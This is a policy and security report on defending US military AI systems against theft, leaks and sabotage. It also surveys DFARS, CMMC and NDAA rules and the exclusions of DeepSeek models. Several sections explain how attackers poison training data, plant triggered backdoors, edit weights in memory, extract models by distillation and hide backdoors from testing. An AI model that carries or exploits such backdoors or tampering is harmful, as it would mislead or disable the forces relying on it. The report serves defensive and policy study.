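# Protecting Defence AI Systems Against Espionage and Sabotage: Supply Chains, Security Rules and Excluded Suppliers

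## Why AI systems can serve espionage and sabotage

Protecting a defence AI system against espionage and sabotage means keeping an adversary from stealing it, reading what its users tell it, or changing it so that it fails or misleads. Much of that work is ordinary computer security. Some of it is new, because the model at the centre of an AI system gets its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. The problem also extends to commercial systems. The US Department of Defense is adopting commercial chatbot models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, so the datasets, software and hosting behind those models now affect military work.

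### How a model is made, and who handles it

A model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers inside it that determine which output it produces for each input. The language models behind chatbots have billions of them. A training program sets the weights automatically, starting from arbitrary values. It runs an example through the model, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for many examples. Anyone who has the finished weights can run or alter the model.

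Building an AI system starts with training examples, and outsiders help produce most of them. Developers gather data from web crawls, commercial feeds and their own records. Human annotators or labelling programs attach the answers that the model should learn, and more software filters and reformats the result. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a data vendor can change how it cleans data, or a crawling service how it filters pages, and the change enters the dataset without any notice. Some public datasets are little more than lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what the next developer downloads from that address. The US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies estimate that gaining enough control to do damage costs roughly $1,000 in many instances, and $60 for one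 dataset (NSA, 2025).

The first long training run, called pretraining, uses the largest dataset and costs so much that only a few organisations do it. Most others take a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A defence contractor might fine-tune a general image model on photographs of armoured vehicles. Some pretrained models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download the weights, usually from a public registry such as Hugging Face, and run them on their own machines. The user then controls the machines but relies on a file that somebody else made. Other developers keep the weights and let customers send in questions over a network, so customers never see the file and their questions leave their own systems.

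Before a model goes into service, engineers often round its weights to fewer digits so that it fits on smaller hardware, such as a computer aboard a vehicle. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), written at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, cites research in which the rounding itself triggered behaviour that an attacker had prepared. Engineers then connect the model to documents it can search, programs it can operate and filters that block unwanted answers. A host, which may be a cloud company or the ministry's own data centre, runs the system on specialised chips. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects typical of such a system draw in 11,508 other packages, about 392 million lines of code in all.

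Developers keep changing AI systems after deployment by retraining on new data, tightening filters or swapping one model for another. The provider of a hosted model can also replace the weights without telling its customers. In one much-cited case, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers had no earlier version to return to. Earlier test results may therefore not apply to the version in use, so the NSA calls for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model.

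### Theft, leaks and tampering

There are public, real-world cases of theft, leaks and tampering. However, the evidence for the most worrying form of tampering, planted behaviour in a model that appears only when a signal triggers it, comes mainly from experiments.

An adversary that steals the model a drone uses to recognise vehicles can test any number of camouflage patterns on its own copy until the model fails to recognise a tank. Smith and Ingram explain that an attacker with the weights can calculate which small changes to an image will cause an error, whereas an attacker without them has to find those changes through repeated queries. Theft also saves money. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and describes the weights as the end-product of that investment. Many of the safeguards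 against misuse are also in the weights, so a thief can try to remove them with further training. The training data are another target, and an attacker can steal them from storage or sometimes reconstruct examples by querying the finished model.

A thief can steal a model by copying its file or by extraction, also called distillation, which means questioning the model many times and training another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to Alibaba and counted more than 3,500 accounts that it called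 fraudulent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). These accusations come from the victim and its government, though they are unusually specific. Extraction reproduces a model's abilities but not its original weights, so the copy reveals less than a stolen file would about how the original fails.

Insiders have also taken AI secrets. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases, including that of a Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI secrets to found a company in China. But these cases concern source code and trade secrets, and none is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights.

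Defence information can leak through ordinary use of an AI model, without anyone stealing the model. If an analyst asks a hosted chatbot to summarise a report on submarine maintenance, the text goes to the host's machines, may stay in its logs, and may be used to train a later version. The host's staff, including support engineers in other countries, may be able to read the text on those machines, and so may an intruder. A series of questions can reveal more than any single document, because it shows what the analyst is trying to find out. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre, the NSA and six other allied agencies, advises organisations to establish which vendors can see their data, how those vendors use it, and whether it passes through or is stored in a foreign country.

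In the most telling public case, Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had routed live customer conversations through Claude, some containing sensitive information, and had used the replies as training data. If that is right, people using a Chinese service were also sending their words to an American company, with nothing in the chat window to show it. Western ministries fear leaks in the opposite direction. Data can also leak through the surrounding software. Early in 2026 attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a common component of AI systems, that stole its users' cloud credentials and access keys. Researchers at the security firm Wiz broke into private customer files on SAP's AI platform and private models on Hugging Face in order to report the weaknesses. Their work shows that such access was possible, but not that spies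 had used it.

Attackers can tamper with an AI system through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. The aim is often a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Smith and Ingram describe an early demonstration in which a model recognised traffic signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a small yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. Reese and colleagues give an example closer to defence, in which an attacker poisons the training data of an AI system that monitors a network for intruders, and later evades it by hiding the trigger in their own traffic.

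An attacker with access to a model's weights can edit them directly instead of tampering with the training data. An attacker with access to the hardware may not even need the stored model, because the weights can be changed in memory. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium did this remotely and greatly raised the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attack took less than a minute, but it generally required a foothold on a network with access to certain management chips, and some security settings had to be off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this kind of attack.

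In a January 2026 report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen outside laboratories and that most disclosed cases are academic proofs of concept or fairly crude attempts. NCSC-NZ repeats a finding that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it names no victim. Both statements can be true, because poisoning covers much more than backdoors. The pro-Russia Pravda network of websites has tried to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda by filling the web with it, and Atlantic Council researchers later found popular chatbots citing its pages. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by interfering with the code.

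Attackers are known to put more familiar kinds of malware into model files. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five more that users had downloaded 2,428 times by late November 2026. The harm came from code and instructions added to the files, not from what the models had learned.

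The lack of known backdoors is not very reassuring. A good backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and a state that had planted one in a military system would have good reason to save it for a war. But Smith and Ingram warn that attacks from academic papers may fail under operational conditions, and that an intruder who already has access to a system can often do harm by simpler means, such as slowing it down or flooding its operators with false alarms.

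### Why ordinary software safeguards miss part of this

Scanners, safe file formats and access controls help against malware in a model file, though NCSC-NZ notes that infected files still get past the checks on popular sharing sites. These measures do not protect as well against harmful behaviour that a model has learned.

A reviewer reading source code can spot a backdoor, such as a line that admits anyone with a certain password, but a model's weights contain no such line. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish files such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, from trained models, whose behaviour "cannot be inferred from inspection alone". A backdoor can also require only a tiny change to the model. A Microsoft researcher planted one by changing ten neurons in a model with eight billion weights, according to TechRadar's *Model weights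 need the same level of scrutiny as code*.

Testing the model on examples catches general incompetence, but it catches a backdoor only if the tester happens to include the trigger. If none of ten thousand test images contains the yellow square, the poisoned model can score exactly as well as a clean one.

The usual integrity checks do not show whether the maker, or an intruder in the maker's systems, tampered with a model before its release. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows only that the file has not changed since it was published. For conventional software, an independent party can make a stronger check by compiling the published source code again and comparing the result, bit for bit, with the program on offer. NCSC-NZ recommends a similar check for models, in which developers release the components and instructions so that users can build the model themselves and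 verify it. Cesarano and Monperrus hold that this is impossible for training, because the chips do not perform their calculations in the same order each time. Small rounding differences build up over millions of steps, so two untampered runs end with different weights, and a mismatch does not prove tampering. Their objection seems decisive for the training run itself, but the advice is still useful for steps that repeat exactly, such as packaging a file or converting it to another format. An intruder inside a legitimate training centre could still produce a backdoored model with valid signatures.

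AI models are also harder to repair than conventional software. A vendor that finds a flaw in its code can rewrite the faulty lines, and anyone can read the correction. The developer of a backdoored model can retrain it from clean data, at full cost, or try to remove the bad behaviour by fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem, since some of the vulnerability may remain. If the fault lies in a pretrained model, every model built on it may also be compromised.

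### Sabotage and ordinary unreliability

Models also fail with no enemy involved. In spring 2026 a false intelligence report, prepared with the help of AI, claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and the US military almost boarded the ship. Nobody has suggested that anyone had tampered with the model. The cause of the error would hardly have mattered during a boarding, but it matters a great deal afterwards, because an unreliable model needs better data and closer human checking, while sabotage casts doubt on everything else from the same source.

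NSA's rule of thumb is that a slow decline in a model's performance probably reflects drift, the natural divergence of the world from the data the model learned from, while an abrupt change more likely means an attack. The rule will catch clumsy attacks, but a backdoor has no measurable effect until someone triggers it. Smith and Ingram also observe that attackers can exploit drift by feeding bad inputs to a model that keeps learning in service.

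Examining a model does not always reveal whether someone sabotaged it. Reese and colleagues found that models learn false shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with the grass that usually surrounds them, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these just like a planted trigger. An investigator who finds such a shortcut therefore has to look for signs of intent in the records of where the training data came from and who could change it.

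## Which defence rules apply to an AI system

No single US rule covers the security of defence AI. Contractors have to follow general rules on protecting government information, and the Department of Defense has to approve a system's security before the department's staff use it. In December 2025, Congress ordered rules specifically for AI, but no public version had been found a year later.

In a hypothetical contract, a prime contractor supplies the Department with an AI assistant that helps maintenance staff decide which vehicles to repair first and which parts to order. The contractor made the assistant by fine-tuning an open-weight model on 50,000 unclassified repair records, and a subcontractor hosts it. The contractor's engineers also write software with a commercial coding assistant, which the Department does not buy.

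### General rules on protecting information

The Department puts most security duties into contracts through standard clauses in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The main clause for information security is 252.204-7012, usually shortened to 7012. A contractor that accepts it must protect the Department's sensitive unclassified information on its own computers and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It must also put the same duties into subcontracts that involve such information, a requirement lawyers call a flow-down.

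The clause mainly concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI). This information is not secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect it. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* gives technical drawings and specifications as examples. The 50,000 repair records are unclassified, but some could easily contain CUI, such as an extract from a restricted technical manual.

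Contractors that hold CUI must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Revision 2 is the version in force for defence contracts. The controls cover areas such as who can log in, how staff watch for intruders and what they do after a break-in. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's client alert *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), contractors must also document how they meet the controls, post a self-assessed compliance score in a government database and reaffirm it every year.

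Less sensitive material, called federal contract information, needs only basic safeguards, such as limiting access and guarding against malicious code. It includes non-public information that a contractor generates for the government under a contract, so the code the engineers write for the maintenance assistant would normally count.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Department's scheme for checking that contractors follow these rules. A contractor's level depends on the information it handles, with Level 1 for federal contract information and Level 2 for CUI. Depending on the contract, a Level 2 contractor either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside company. Government assessors do the checking at Level 3. The Department planned to introduce the scheme in four phases, which are stages in the timetable that people often confuse with the levels. Phase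 I, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

These rules help protect against theft and leaks. Intruders will find it harder to steal repair records, or model weights on the same network, from a contractor that meets all 110 controls. The rules also apply when staff send information to an outside AI service. OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* warns that a contractor makes a false claim if it reports compliance while its employees paste CUI into AI services that lack authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services. OSIbeyond is a vendor with a commercial interest in such warnings, but this one follows from the purpose of the rules, since the pasted text leaves the contractor's computers.

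The rules protect much less against sabotage. If someone poisoned the open-weight model before the contractor downloaded it, the contractor could meet every control and still deliver a model with a backdoor, because the controls cover the protection of information, not what a model has learned. It is also unclear whether weights trained on CUI count as CUI. A model can leak its training data, so the cautious course is to protect the fine-tuned weights as carefully as the records.

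### The suspension of outside assessments

On 13 July 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended Phase II of CMMC. Phase II was due to begin on 10 November and would have required outside assessments for many contracts involving CUI. Phase I self-assessments, Revision 2 of the NIST controls and clause 7012 all remain in force, according to the official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026). The Department also said that it would carry out some assessments itself.

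During the suspension, program offices may require only self-assessments, at Level 1 or Level 2. They may not ask for an outside assessment at Level 2 or a government assessment at Level 3, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026). The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) instructs contracting officers to depart from the published purchasing regulations. They must amend open solicitations as soon as practicable, and remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change.

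The July deviation was the second revision, and a third had followed by September. A contractor that reads only the published DFARS may therefore be following out-of-date text, and should ask the contracting officer which deviation applies. *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028*, by the security services vendor Hive Systems, rejects a rumour that the third revision delayed CMMC by two years.

Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, said that the cost and paperwork were driving small firms away from defence work and that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, put the cost for some individual firms at nearly $600,000. The dispute within the government began before the suspension.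 Mondaq's *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026) notes that the White House listed CMMC among costly regulations in March 2025, with an estimated impact of $42.26 billion, yet the Department finalised the contract rule six months later.

The Department asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents were contractors affected by the scheme, so their responses are better evidence of its cost than of its effect on security. But Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

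The suspension leaves the duty to protect information in place but removes an independent check on whether contractors do so. Contractors that lie about their compliance can still be sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money, but the government first has to discover the lie. Davies also wants less reliance on assessments that capture a single moment. The criticism is fair for AI systems, because a contractor can swap one model for another the week after an assessor leaves. However, the Department has not yet replaced those assessments with anything more continuous.

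Davies gave a task force 60 days to review the scheme and promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports. By December 2026, there was no public sign that the Department had decided to restore or replace the outside assessments.

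### What Congress ordered for AI

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly US law on defence policy. Two sections of the 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal directly with the security of the Department's AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address model tampering, model extraction, data leakage, supply chain attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It must also cover model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file, and prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model harmful instructions, for example inside a document it reads. The list does not mention data poisoning, though tampering and supply chain attacks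 seem broad enough to include it.

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, and cover staff training and the security of a system throughout its life. All these duties fall on the Department, so a contractor has no new duty under section 1512 until the Department changes a contract or regulation to carry out the policy.

Congress also asked for a review of the Department's existing practices, with a report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify security gaps and assess the risks from AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. It must also set out what further powers, money or laws the Department needs.

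*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is more important for contractors. It requires the Secretary to develop a security framework for AI and then make contractors follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft, accidental exposure, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The Department must build it, as far as feasible, on existing standards, including the NIST series and CMMC. Congress wanted the Department to extend CMMC, but the Department has suspended part of it.

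Summaries of these sections can be wrong or incomplete, so they are worth checking against the law itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but those words are in section 1513. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) says that the Department will amend the DFARS, but the law also allows "other similar action", so the Department could impose the new duties another way.

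Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as Crowell & Moring point out. The Secretary only had to update Congress on progress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. OSIbeyond told contractors to expect a plan with timelines and milestones that month, but the law makes the plan part of the framework and sets no separate date for it. Crowell & Moring also note that CMMC, which Congress first provided for in the 2020 act, took years to finalise.

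#### Who and what section 1513 covers

Congress defined the covered technology broadly, as any AI or machine learning system that the Department acquires, together with the components involved in developing and deploying it. The definition lists source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, development data, and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. In the invented contract, the definition covers the fine-tuned weights and the 50,000 repair records.

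A covered entity develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under a contract or other agreement with the Department. The prime contractor clearly qualifies. The subcontractor hosts the assistant, but its agreement is with the prime contractor, so the definition does not seem to cover it directly. The Department could solve this by requiring contractors to include the same obligations in their subcontracts, as it already does in clause 7012. The developer of the open-weight model may have no agreement with anyone in the chain, in which case the contractor would be responsible for a model it did not make.

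Whether the definition covers the coding assistant is harder to determine. The Department does not acquire the assistant, so it is not itself a covered system. But the contractor may use it to write the maintenance assistant's code, and the definition extends to components involved in development. Congress listed source code as a component but not the tools used to produce it, apart from evaluation software. The more natural reading therefore excludes the coding assistant, though the Department could decide the question when it writes the rules.

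#### How strict the rules would be

Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the damage that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy, and does not set out numbered tiers. The Department must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and for commanding forces.

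The same system can need different levels of protection against theft and tampering. A thief would gain little from copying the maintenance assistant's general abilities, because anyone can download the model it is built on. But an enemy who altered the assistant to recommend the wrong repairs could keep vehicles out of action.

Congress also preferred general rules to AI-specific ones. Where feasible, the Department must design the additional requirements for defending against highly capable attackers to apply to all its software, although it may add components for highly capable AI. This could spare contractors two overlapping sets of rules for the same servers. General rules would work well for access controls but less well for backdoors. But the preference covers only those additional requirements, and the framework as a whole must still address data poisoning and tampering.

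The contract rules must, as far as practicable, be narrow and fit the particular task, so a company that only hosts a model need not have the same duties as one that trains it. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the harm from slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefits. This instruction gives contractors a legal basis for objecting to a requirement that is slow or expensive to meet, but it does not let the Department abandon the framework.

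### What existed by December 2026

The Department of War's chief information officer keeps a public list of policies, the *Library*. On 19 July 2026, a month after the deadline for the section 1512 policy, it contained neither that policy nor the section 1513 framework. Both may still have existed, because some memoranda on the list are open only to people with a Department identity card. By December 2026, there was no known public copy of the policy, the framework, the June status update or the August report. Congress did not require the Department to publish the update or the report, so the committees may have received them privately.

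The Department's closest thing to an AI security standard, the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (Department of Defense, 2025), is older than the act. Its second version is dated 14 July 2025. The guide applies to AI systems that the Department operates, or that a contractor or other organisation operates on its behalf. It matches threats at each stage of a system's life to security controls that could reduce them, and draws heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE.

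The Department presents these measures as guidance and lets system owners choose the ones that are appropriate and feasible. Owners must still go through authorization, in which an official reviews a system's security risks and decides whether it may operate. Owners who depart from the standard controls must record why in a security plan and track any remaining risk. An authorizing official could reasonably ask why an owner had ignored a measure in the guide, so a contractor may feel pressure to follow the guidance even though it is voluntary.

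The guide also recommends reviewing a system's outputs, at least at each reauthorization, in case they need stronger protection than its inputs. For example, the maintenance assistant's summary of every vehicle awaiting parts could show an enemy which units are unready to fight, even though a single repair record reveals little. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but the Department advises their owners to use it during upgrades and annual reviews.

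Other rules were only proposals, which contractors can prepare for but are not bound by. In June 2026 the council responsible for government-wide purchasing rules proposed a common CUI rule based on Revision 3 of the NIST controls, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Agencies would have to identify the CUI in each contract on a standard form, which would help with contractors' complaints that officials mark CUI inconsistently. A month earlier the Department proposed broader reporting of foreign ownership for contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, generally excluding commercial products and services, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026).

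Congress may also change the law again. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version of the 2027 authorization bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026. A motion to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed eight days earlier. Field (2026) compared the two versions in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* and found proposals for grants to small firms seeking CMMC certification and for a DFARS change to stop government data being used to train commercial models. No final act had been publicly reported at the time of writing. The 2026 act became law in mid-December, so anyone relying on these sections should check whether Congress has since amended them.

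### Speed and binding rules

While these rules remain unwritten, the Department is trying to adopt AI faster. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release and to treat this as a primary criterion in buying them. He listed security authorizations and testing among the possible "blockers" to rapid adoption. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

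Moving quickly could also improve security. Newer models may resist attack better, and Hegseth says that the leading ones are becoming more robust. A long review can leave staff using an old model with known flaws, or tempt them to use an unapproved one. If expensive rules drive small suppliers away, the Department will depend more on the few that remain. But Hegseth's memorandum does not discuss stolen or poisoned models, so it gives no estimate of the security risks of faster adoption.

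The main argument for binding rules is that contractors and program managers have too little incentive to adopt security controls voluntarily. A contractor pays for testing and protection, but the armed forces suffer most of the harm if an enemy sabotages a model. If security work is optional, a contractor that skips it can offer a lower price. Few program managers will volunteer for a control that delays them by a month, because Hegseth told the Department's AI office to rank many of their projects by speed and impact.

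The 30-day target is also far shorter than current authorization times. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, that authorizations in the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer. Part of the problem is duplicated work. If the Air Force has certified a model for predicting engine faults, the Navy does not have to accept any of that evidence when it considers the model for ship turbines. Courtney doubts that the Barrier Removal Board will solve this, because it deals with obstacles one at a time. He proposes a standing certification process that the services would share.

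Shared evidence would save time without leaving a model untested. Congress took a similar approach in section 1521 of the 2026 act, which the Congressional Research Service describes as setting mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted systems. These ideas seem better than general waivers because they reduce delays while keeping the checks. Some 30-day deadlines would still be unrealistic, because a new model needs new tests.

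The board cannot waive sections 1512 and 1513, which are statutes, or the federal law requiring agencies to protect systems that contractors run for them. It may be able to waive steps in the Department's own authorization procedures. A contractor should not treat such a waiver as a change to its contract and should keep following clause 7012 unless the contracting officer says otherwise in writing.

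The Washington Examiner's August opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the administration's direction as moving faster and cutting bureaucracy while keeping "the security requirement real". It cited the CMMC suspension and an executive order of 2 June that promotes AI for cyber defence but rejects licences for AI development. Cutting bureaucracy while keeping security requirements is possible in principle, but contractors still have no published requirement to meet for AI-specific threats.

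### Sorting the duties in the example

The table sorts the contractor's duties by legal status. It leaves out section 1532 of the 2026 act, which separately bans certain AI linked to adversary states and could rule out the open-weight model or the coding assistant.

| Part of the contract | In force | Ordered but not yet public | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair records and fine-tuned model | Clause 7012 and the 110 NIST controls for CUI; basic safeguards for other contract information; a CMMC self-assessment at the level in the contract | Section 1513 protection for data, code and weights | The tailoring guide's measures for developing models |
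| Hosting by the subcontractor | The same information safeguards through flow-down; 72-hour incident reports; authorization of the system by the Department | Section 1513 protection for hosting, if the Department extends it to subcontractors | The tailoring guide's measures for deployment and monitoring |
| Engineers' coding assistant | The same information safeguards for any CUI or contract information that engineers enter | Probably nothing, unless the Department treats the tool as a component of the delivered system | The tailoring guide does not directly apply, but its list of threats is useful |

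The contractor should first ask the Department to confirm in writing whether the repair records contain CUI. If they do, the contractor needs a Level 2 self-assessment and a host that can meet the same standard, and it must stop engineers from pasting the records into a coding assistant without suitable authorization. If they do not, the basic safeguards may be enough for the records, but the assistant still needs the Department's approval.

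The Department must also decide whether the assistant is a national security system. The definition in the July class deviation includes equipment integral to a weapon and systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military missions. It excludes systems for routine administrative and business purposes, such as logistics, from the mission-critical group. An assistant that schedules repairs at a depot probably falls within that exclusion. If the contractor later built the same model into a combat vehicle to diagnose faults in the vehicle's weapons, it might count as a national security system, and the Department would then have additional powers to exclude suppliers it considered a risk.

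## Checking for AI linked to adversary states

Section 1532 of the 2026 act bars contractors from using AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek to perform a US defence contract, even on their own machines. The Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Director of National Intelligence have also each issued an order against the company under an older law. The status of models from other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba's Qwen, is less certain. A contractor has to find out who is behind each model it uses, check those names against the law and several official lists, and remove the model, report it or seek a waiver if there is a match.

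Excluding suppliers by name is an established practice in US government purchasing. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorization act barred agencies from buying certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese companies. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) describes the AI provisions of the 2026 act as continuing that approach. DHS guidance on the reorganised purchasing rules lists section 889 in the same subpart as bans on the Russian software company Kaspersky and on TikTok.

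Section 889 is stricter than section 1532 in one respect, because it also stops agencies from contracting with companies that use the banned equipment outside their government work. Section 1532 applies only to use "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Department. A contractor's marketing staff could therefore use DeepSeek for commercial customers, if that work did not contribute to a defence contract.

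### Finding out who is behind a model

For the maintenance assistant in the hypothetical contract, the contractor should start with the open-weight model it downloaded. It needs to record the developer, the developer's owners and funders, the host, and any earlier model the developer built on. File names don't reliably show a model's origin. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several models that it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. A contractor could see "Llama" in the name of one of them and take it for an American product.

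A developer's owners and funders matter because section 1532 also covers companies connected with High Flyer, DeepSeek's Chinese parent. A company register may list shareholders, but it will rarely show everyone who has provided money, computers or staff. The contractor should ask the developer for a written statement naming them and keep it.

A model's host mainly affects the risk of leaks. If the subcontractor runs a DeepSeek model in Virginia, the repair records may never leave the United States, but the contractor still breaks section 1532 because the ban depends on who developed the model. If the subcontractor instead runs an American model in a Chinese company's data centre, section 1532 does not ban the model, but the contractor would struggle to protect the records as clause 7012 requires.

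The engineers' coding assistant needs the same check, since many of these tools let users choose among models from different developers. An engineer who used a DeepSeek model to write code for the maintenance assistant would be using it to perform the contract, even though the Department never buys the coding tool. An undisclosed base model is harder to find. Comparing two models' weights can sometimes show that they share an origin, but the search should start with the developer's records.

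The contractor then has to search the official lists. The Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List combines several government lists of foreign parties under export restrictions or sanctions. SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, posts the exclusion orders. The Department of Defense keeps the section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, which it must publish every year until the end of 2030, according to its June notice in the Federal Register (2026).

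Lists can change at short notice. The Department announced a new 1260H list on 13 February 2026, withdrew it, and issued an almost identical one on 10 June. The one notable difference, according to DLA Piper (2026), was that the June version kept two Chinese memory chip makers, Yangtze Memory Technologies and ChangXin Memory Technologies. Contractors should record the date and version of every list they check, and check again before delivery.

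The Department also vets suppliers itself. Its guidance on vendor threat mitigation, which took effect in February 2026, sets common procedures for assessing companies that support military operations. According to ExecutiveGov, officials must look for links to foreign adversaries, criminal networks and extremist organisations, and protect personnel, equipment and installations from espionage and sabotage. They refer certain assessments to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency or the Department's supply chain threat analysts. The guidance gives these duties to officials rather than contractors. It does not list forbidden AI, and a supplier that appears on no list could still fail the vetting.

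The Department's proposal to broaden reporting of foreign ownership may make ownership easier to check. It would extend disclosure to 38,000 contractors, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. Lawyers and industry groups complained that its exemption for commercial contractors was unclear. The exemption could matter a great deal for AI, because most of the models contractors use are commercial products.

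### What section 1532 bans

Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, but Congress told the Secretary of Defense only to consider banning AI from a much larger group of companies.

The outright ban applies to "covered artificial intelligence". *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines this as any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, or by an entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. It also covers AI from any entity in which High Flyer directly or indirectly owns at least a 20% stake. The Secretary had until 17 January 2026, 30 days after the act became law, to require the removal of covered AI from the Department's systems and devices. The contractor ban had to take effect by the same date. Congress wrote that ban into the statute itself, so unlike section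 1513, it does not depend on new contract rules.

The 20% test can cover a company that has never dealt directly with High Flyer. Suppose High Flyer owns half of a holding company that owns 40% of an AI developer. Multiplying the two gives High Flyer an indirect stake of 20%, which just meets the threshold. Congress did not specify how to calculate an indirect stake, so a contractor with a supplier near the threshold should ask the Department.

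A smaller stake may also trigger the ban. If High Flyer put new money into a start-up in return for 5% of its shares, it would have funded the start-up, and that alone seems to bring the start-up's AI under the ban. Congress set no minimum amount for funding or support. Freshfields also warns that nobody knows how broadly officials will interpret "successor" AI. The term must at least include later DeepSeek models, since otherwise the company could escape the ban by releasing a new version.

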